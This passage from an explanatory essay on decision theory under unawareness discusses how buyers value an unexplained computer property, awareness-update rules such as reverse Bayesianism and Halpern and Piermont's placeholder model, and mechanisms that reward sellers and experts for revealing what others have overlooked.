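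If the second group pays more for velms, that counts against A3. If the first group pays more, that counts against A2 as well. If neither group pays more, the result is consistent with all three principles, because they require only equal values. The experimenter also cannot tell the second group what velms are good for, since that would add a named property to the list. Any extra they pay has to come from what they expect of the unexplained feature.

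Participants might just like the word. To check this, the experimenter can tell a fourth group that "velm" means only that a device won a lottery, and see if they pay the same extra amount. He can also announce that he put two labels on the wrong boxes. If participants then pay more for the other box, they care about what the word stands for, not the sticker.

Testing A1 requires a different comparison. The experimenter tells the second group that "velm" now stands for another unexplained feature, and says which devices now count as velms. The devices stay the same. If participants pay less for a device that no longer counts as a velm, their values violate A1 but are consistent with A2.

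A preference for velms in the first group would be the hardest result to interpret. It would mean that people were somehow detecting the feature, as the paint customer detects a difference between two reds, and the experimenter would need to know whether they had words for it. He can have a participant describe the devices she prefers, rather than give her reasons, and then ask someone else to use the description to pick out the velms in 20 new pairs. Someone who is guessing gets 15 or more right about 2% of the time. If readers of her description do no better than guessing, while she keeps choosing velms, her words do not convey the difference. The readers might just understand her words differently than she does, so he should also give the description back to her with a written list of measurements for each new device, and see whether she can find the velms without handling them.

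## What changes when she learns the missing property?

Suppose the seller explains QP to the magazine reader. She learns a new term, and she may also learn that the machine in the shop has QP and what QP would do for her. Decision theorists have a standard rule for learning facts, called conditioning. If she learns that *A* is true, her new probability for *B* is her old probability for "*A* and *B*" divided by her old probability for *A*. The rule doesn't cover learning a new term, because she had no probability for any sentence that contains it.

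A new term can still change her beliefs. Halpern and Piermont mention a mathematician who hears of the Riemann hypothesis for the first time. Even if he learns nothing about whether it is true, he may change his methods of proof and his opinion of other claims.

### Replacing a placeholder

In *Dynamic Awareness*, someone who hears that a machine has QP updates twice: she becomes aware of the sentence, and then she conditions on its being true. Only the awareness step is new. It relies on shadow propositions, the placeholders for whatever she cannot articulate. Each state she considers possible contains some number of them, perhaps none, and each one is true or false there. When she becomes aware of a new sentence, she does the following:

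1. She drops every state that has fewer shadow propositions than the sentence has new propositions.
2. In each remaining state, she decides which shadow proposition each new one replaces. The new proposition takes over its truth value. If there are several candidates, she can keep several versions of the state and divide its probability among them however she likes.
3. She divides all the probabilities by the total probability of the states she kept, so that they add up to 1.

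To see the effect, return to the magazine reader who suspects that "quantum computer" is only a sales term. She considers three states possible:

| State | Probability before | Shadow propositions | Is the machine faster at her work? | Does it need special cooling? | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | none | no | no | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | *x* (true) | yes | no | 0.6 |
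| 3 | 0.2 | *x* (true), *y* (false) | yes | yes | 0.4 |

The seller now says that the machine either has QP or doesn't, which gives her no information about the machine. But state 1 has no placeholder for QP to replace, so she drops that state, and the probabilities of the other two double.

She is now certain that the machine is faster at her work, although she previously thought the chances were even and nobody has mentioned speed. She is less sure about cooling, because the probability that the machine needs it has risen from 0.2 to 0.4. She can also now doubt whether the machine has QP, which she could not do before. In state 2, QP must be *x*, so the machine has it. In state 3, QP could be *x* or *y*. If she divides the 0.4 probability of state 3 into 0.3 for *x* and 0.1 for *y*, she thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the machine has QP.

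Oddly, the discovery also makes her a little more confident that she isn't missing anything else. Before it, she was fully aware only in state 1, which had probability 0.5. Now she is fully aware in state 2, which has probability 0.6, because QP has used up the only placeholder there. In one of Halpern and Piermont's examples, an agent who makes a discovery becomes certain that there is nothing left to discover.

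They say that an agent could decide that none of her placeholders fits the new term. Their definition doesn't allow this, since every state with enough placeholders must keep its share of the probability. Suppose the seller had mentioned an unfamiliar kind of hinge instead of QP. In state 2 she would have to identify the hinge with *x*, the only thing she thought she was missing. To avoid this, we could give every state some spare placeholders for features that don't matter, or let her reject a match.

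The 2020 model has no definitions, but adding them would help here. Suppose "quantum computer" means "computer with *x*" in states 2 and 3. If the seller says that QP is what makes a computer quantum, she knows that QP replaces *x*, and her doubt about *y* disappears. Having the concept first therefore lets her know where the property belongs when she learns of it.

If she gave no probability to any state with enough placeholders, the rule doesn't constrain her new beliefs. The model grows quickly when it includes several people. When one of two people makes a discovery that the other doesn't notice, the model needs extra states for the other person's outdated beliefs, and more for what the discoverer knows about those beliefs. In one example, this increases the number of states from three to eight.

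### Should the old probabilities stay in proportion?

The best-known rule for growing awareness comes from Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. It requires the relative likelihoods of old events to stay the same. If *P* gives her probabilities before the discovery and *P*⁺ gives them afterwards, then for any two old events *A* and *B* that exclude each other and have positive probability,

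*P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*) = *P*⁺(*A*) / *P*⁺(*B*).

Schipper (2025) gives an example with an urn in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*. Someone thinks the next ball will be red with probability 1/2, blue with probability 1/4, and some new colour with probability 1/4. She then draws a green ball. She might now assign 3/16 to green and 1/16 to further new colours, and leave red and blue unchanged. Reverse Bayesianism also allows other numbers, as long as red stays twice as likely as blue.

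The philosopher Richard Bradley defends the rule as a form of conservatism. Suppose you think there is a 0.2 chance that tomorrow will be cold and cloudy, and it then occurs to you that it might also be humid. Your categories were too coarse, but that gives you no reason to change the 0.2 chance you gave to cold and cloudy weather.

The update in the three-state example violates the rule, since "faster" and "not faster" were equally likely before and only "faster" is possible afterwards. Halpern and Piermont think such changes are often reasonable, because the existence of something one had missed can itself be evidence. They describe a man who is fairly sure he is aware of everything relevant, sees a woman behaving strangely, and concludes that she is irrational. When he becomes aware of a fact he had overlooked, he realizes that he didn't fully understand the situation, so he thinks it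 more likely that she has a good reason for her behavior.

The two rules disagree only when the discovery makes her drop a state. States 2 and 3 keep their odds of three to two, so only the loss of state 1 changes her probabilities. If every state she considers possible has enough placeholders, she drops none of them, and every old sentence about the machine keeps its probability. This is true of the magazine reader who knows that "quantum computer" applies to *q* and not to *c*. She already knows that she is missing a property, so hearing of QP doesn't surprise her. The two rules agree about her but disagree about the buyer who suspected a sales term. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have since generalised the theory so that a discovery can rule out old states, as happens to state 1.

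Schipper raises a different problem, which affects people who are not fully confident in their own probabilities. Suppose someone gives weight 0.9 to the opinion that *p* has probability 1/2 and weight 0.1 to the opinion that it has probability 2/3, and she acts on whichever opinion has more weight. She then becomes aware of *q* and sees ten equally good ways to extend the first opinion to *q*, but only one way to extend the second. Each of the ten gets weight 0.09, and the other keeps 0.1. She now acts on the second opinion, so her working probability for *p* jumps from 1/2 to 2/3, even though every extension preserves the old proportions. If she averaged the opinions instead of acting on the one with more weight, her probability for *p* would be about 0.52 both before and after.

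### The other tenant and the other tails

In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) gives two cases that are harder to answer. In one, you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give probability 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to the singer being Bob. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so you also give 0.5 to "the singer is a tenant". Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant.

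Reverse Bayesianism keeps the landlord exactly as likely as a tenant to be the singer. The singer must be one or the other, so each gets probability 0.5. The rule also keeps the landlord exactly as likely as Bob, so Bob gets 0.5 too. You can become aware that the other tenant might be the singer, but you have to give that possibility probability zero.

In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. You then become aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The same argument gives Stonehenge probability zero. Sensible answers would look something like this, with numbers chosen to fit Mahtani's judgments:

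| Case | Landlord or heads | Bob or lion | Other tenant or Stonehenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Coin | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

After the discovery, the landlord should remain as probable as Bob, but heads should remain as probable as tails, not the lion. The probabilities had the same pattern in both cases before the discovery, so a rule based only on those probabilities can't give the right answer in both.

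Steele and Stefánsson agree that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality, and they give their own counterexamples. In one, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after saying she had to work late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. When another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise birthday party, an affair becomes less likely relative to their just being warm friends. In a second example, closer to the magazine reader's, thinking of a new property connects things you already knew. You are wondering whether a foreign film will be a thriller or a comedy, and it occurs to you that the difficulty of the language also matters. You already know that the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you expect simple language. Since you associate simple language with thrillers, a thriller becomes more likely.

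Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker rule, on which only probabilities given how things were before must stay the same. Mahtani's coin is a counterexample to this too. Here "how things were before" is "heads or lion", and the probability of the lion given that is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, instead of 0.5. They conclude that there is probably no general conservative rule. In reply to Mahtani, they keep only a restricted version of reverse Bayesianism. On this version, the ratio between *A* and *B* stays the same if the discovery favours neither over the other and each keeps its old probability given how things were before. They acknowledge that this follows by logic alone. It helps us recognise cases where the old ratios survive, but it doesn't determine what to believe.

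Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, hopes to save more of reverse Bayesianism. He separates two stages that the counterexamples combine. A person first revises her awareness, which includes deciding which of her new propositions are the same as which old ones. Only then does she extend her beliefs. Roussos reformulates reverse Bayesianism to apply to the result of the first stage, which lets it handle cases like Mahtani's. In the coin case, for example, you would presumably carry over the division into heads and tails, and in the flat case, the division into people. His model leaves this choice to the agent, though he thinks she should disturb her earlier reasoning as little as possible. Much of her reasoning therefore happens before the rule applies, just as Halpern and Piermont's agent has to decide which placeholder a new term replaces.

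Mahtani thinks you had attitudes to the other tenant all along. News of another tenant would hardly surprise you if you were visiting what looked like communal housing, but it would astonish you if Bob and his landlord were close friends whose small flat you knew well. You hadn't thought of another tenant in either case, so the difference must come from some disposition you already had. Mahtani doesn't extend this explanation to radically new concepts, and QP may be one. But the magazine reader can have attitudes to QP under the description "whatever makes a computer quantum", so her later reaction could still come from attitudes she already had.

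Halpern and Piermont's rule avoids wrong answers in the two cases only because it doesn't determine what to believe. Someone who never suspected that she was missing anything gave the discovery probability zero, and the rule then allows any new beliefs. We may not be able to expect more from a rule. Pettigrew (2022) argues in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* that rationality constrains our response to new possibilities much less than our response to new evidence.

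### What happens to the difference in value?

*Dynamic Awareness* has no utilities, so applying it to the price of a computer goes beyond Halpern and Piermont's results. Suppose the conventional machine *c* is worth 5 to the buyer, and *q* is worth 8 if it is faster at her work and 5 if it isn't.

In the three-state example, *q* is worth 6.5 to her before she hears of QP and 8 afterwards. The difference in value doubles from 1.5 to 3 because she no longer suspects that "quantum computer" is a sales term. It would double even if the seller never told her what QP does.

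Now take the magazine reader who is already sure that some property separates the machines, and who thinks there is an even chance that it would help with her work. She also values *q* at 6.5. What she should do next depends on how much the seller explains:

| What she learns | Value of *q* | Difference from *c* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There is a property called QP, and it makes a computer quantum | 6.5 | 1.5 |
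| QP speeds up her work | 8 | 3 |
| QP does nothing for her work | 5 | 0 |

Learning only the property's name should leave the difference unchanged, because she had already allowed for such a property. Learning what QP does should either raise the difference to 3 or reduce it to 0. These outcomes are equally likely and average 1.5, so by the reflection principle of London and Mohseni, she should not *expect* a rise. If she had been certain from the start that the property was useful, she would have valued *q* at 8, and learning what QP does would only confirm this.

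These cases all presuppose A1 or A2. Under A3, she valued the machines equally until she understood QP, so the explanation can create a difference in value, but there was no earlier difference to confirm or remove.

In the table, only her probabilities change. The utility of "faster at my work" stays the same because she understood it all along. This fits the theory of Karni and Vierø, in which a person's attitudes to risk stay the same after a discovery. Their axiom requires her to rank lotteries over familiar outcomes as she did before. The axiom doesn't apply to "I own a quantum computer", which is too coarse to count as an outcome. If it did, she could not change her mind about owning one on learning that QP is useless to her.

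According to Schipper, he and a co-author tested the assumption about risk in 2017 and could not reject it. But their participants became aware only of extra outcomes in some lotteries. Schipper finds reverse Bayesianism less plausible for discoveries that transform a person's outlook. If QP made possible work that the magazine reader could not have imagined wanting to do, neither 8 nor 5 would have been a good guess at its value.

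An explanation that removes the difference doesn't show that she was irrational to want *q*. In *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø 2021), a person whose awareness grows may abandon her plan and still maintain that it was right given what she was aware of when she made it. But the explanation can reveal that she was mistaken about her own motives. If she learns that QP does nothing for her and would still pay 1.5 more for *q*, she wasn't paying for usefulness, and may just like owning something called a quantum computer.

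### Will the seller explain it?

Halpern and Piermont use restaurant hygiene grades to discuss economists' well-known argument that sellers will volunteer what they know. Suppose there are three grades, and a meal is worth 1, 2 or 3 to a customer, depending on the grade. Half of all restaurants have grade 1, a quarter have grade 2 and a quarter have grade 3.

If nobody displays a grade, the customer will pay the average, 7/4. A restaurant with grade 3 can get 3 by displaying it, so it does. The customer now knows that a restaurant without a sign has grade 1 or 2, and she will pay only 4/3 there. A restaurant with grade 2 therefore displays its grade too and gets 2. Only grade 1 is left, so the customer can infer the grade of any restaurant without a sign. Some economists conclude that the law need not require disclosure.

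The argument fails if the customer has never heard of the grades. She infers nothing from a window without a sign, so she keeps paying 7/4 at any restaurant that doesn't display its grade. Restaurants with grade 1 therefore choose not to display theirs, while those with grade 3 still do.

Whether a restaurant with grade 2 displays its grade depends on how the customer will interpret a grade she is seeing for the first time. In Halpern and Piermont's model, her interpretation determines which placeholder the grade replaces. If she takes it to mean exactly the middle quality, she will pay 2. If she takes it to be one of only two marks, with the other reserved for the best restaurants, she will think the restaurant is twice as likely to be of quality 1 as of quality 2, and she will pay only 4/3. Halpern and Piermont say that the restaurant displays its grade only if it is confident enough that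 she will interpret it correctly. The restaurant sets its price before it knows her interpretation, so if it displays the grade and charges 2, it makes a sale only when she interprets the grade correctly. By our calculation, the chance of that must be above 7/8 to beat the certain 7/4 it gets by not displaying the grade.

The magazine reader is better placed than this customer because she knows that something makes a computer quantum. She can ask the seller what it is and treat an evasive answer as a bad sign. A buyer who lacks even the term "quantum computer" cannot ask this. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, similarly point out that a buyer inviting bids for a project cannot request information about something she is unaware of, but once she is aware of it, she can ask about it and draw conclusions from silence. Asking helps the magazine reader only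 if she believes that the seller knows the answer and can tell a real explanation from one that only sounds impressive.

### Rewarding people for raising awareness

A seller may profit from leaving buyers unaware. As Pram and Schipper report, Li and Schipper (2024) study a seller who is aware of everything and decides whether to tell bidders about characteristics of an object before a second-price auction. Bidders pay a fee to enter. Those who are unaware of a characteristic misjudge their chance of winning and the price they would pay, and the seller does best by setting a fee that exploits these mistakes. Suppose a bidder values the object at 8 and thinks her only rival values it at 4. She expects to win, pay 4 and gain 4, so she would pay a fee of up to 4 to enter. If the rival values it at 10 because of a characteristic she has never heard of, she loses the auction and the seller keeps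 her fee, which gives the seller a reason not to tell her about the characteristic.

Piermont (2024), in *Iterated Revelation*, asks how someone who needs advice can make it worth an expert's while to explain everything. In his example, an investor relies on a broker who earns more commission on some assets than on others. The exchange rate will be good or bad with equal probability, but the investor has never thought about exchange rates. The payoffs are:

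| Asset | Investor, good rate | Investor, bad rate | Broker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The investor can't distinguish a good exchange rate from a bad one, so he has to pick one asset for both cases. He picks Y, which gives him 3 on average and the broker 2. If the broker explained exchange rates, the investor would choose X when the rate is good and Y when it is bad. The investor would then get 5 and the broker 1, so the broker doesn't explain them.

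Piermont solves this by giving the broker a veto. The investor commits to Y unless the broker agrees to replace it. The broker can then explain exchange rates safely, because the investor has to propose something that leaves her with at least 2. His best proposal is Z when the rate is good and Y when it is bad, which gives him 4 and her 3. (The printed example has X when the rate is good and Z when it is bad, but this would give the investor only 2, less than he started with.) They repeat the procedure until the broker rejects a proposal or has nothing new to reveal.

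Repetition matters because the broker may gain by explaining one thing at a time. Suppose the investor hasn't heard of Y either, so he starts with X, which gives him 2 and the broker nothing. If she explained everything at once, he would offer X and Y again, and she would get 1. If she first tells him only about Y, he switches to it, and she gets 2. She then accepts no less than 2 when she explains exchange rates, and she ends up with 3.

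Piermont proves that any arrangement that gets the expert to reveal everything leads to the same outcome as some procedure of this kind. An investor who looks only at the worst case should propose the best contract he can find at each round, as if the expert had nothing more to reveal. But the procedure is useless if the investor can't commit to it. A politician drafting a law, for example, could hardly promise a scientific adviser a veto.

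Under this procedure, the magazine reader would guarantee that the seller will be no worse off for explaining QP. Piermont also assumes that a revelation doesn't change the value of contracts the investor could already describe. This assumption fits a buyer who knew all along that she was missing a property, but not one who suspected a sales term, because for her the value of "buy *q*" rises from 6.5 to 8 as soon as she hears of QP.

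When several people each know of something the others have missed, a single round of bids isn't enough. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Mechanism Design under Unawareness*, give an example in which two firms bid for a project with three cost items. Firm 1 has thought of items *a* and *b*, which would cost it 23 and 41, and bids 64. Firm 2 has thought of *b* and *c*, which would cost it 38 and 29, and bids 67. A mediator then announces all three items, and each firm has to extend its bid to cover them without changing the figures it has already given. Firm 1 adds 16 for *c*, for a total of 80. If *a* would cost firm 2 only 10 (a figure not in the original example), its total is 77, so firm 2 is cheaper despite its higher first bid. The rounds continue until neither firm has anything to add. The firm with the lowest bid gets the project, and the buyer pays it the second-lowest bid, which here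 is 80.

This payment rule gives the firms a reason to be honest about costs, but no reason to mention items that the others have overlooked. The buyer therefore also pays a reward to a firm that reaches the final, complete list before any other firm. Neither firm earns it here, because each had missed an item. A firm can pretend to be aware of less than it is, but not of more, so a large enough reward is sufficient to get the firms to reveal everything. Pram and Schipper prove that at every stage a firm can do no better, as far as it can foresee, than to report truthfully everything it is aware of. The project then goes to the right firm given everything any of them had thought of, even though the buyer could not have listed the items in advance.

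In their more general mechanism, which also covers decisions such as whether to build a public project, the participants pay for one another's rewards. Someone who suspects she is unaware of something may therefore refuse to take part, for fear of having to pay the people who point it out. The procurement auction avoids this problem because the buyer pays the rewards.

Pram and Schipper say that raising awareness can be as simple as remarking that a construction crew "may or may not" find an unexploded wartime bomb near a railway station. Everyone involved knows what a bomb is, so they can immediately work out how finding one would affect them. By contrast, a magazine reader who hears that a computer may or may not have QP can repeat the remark, but until someone tells her what QP does, she has no better idea than before of what the machine is worth to her. A reward for mentioning QP would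 go to the first seller who said the word, even if he hadn't explained it.
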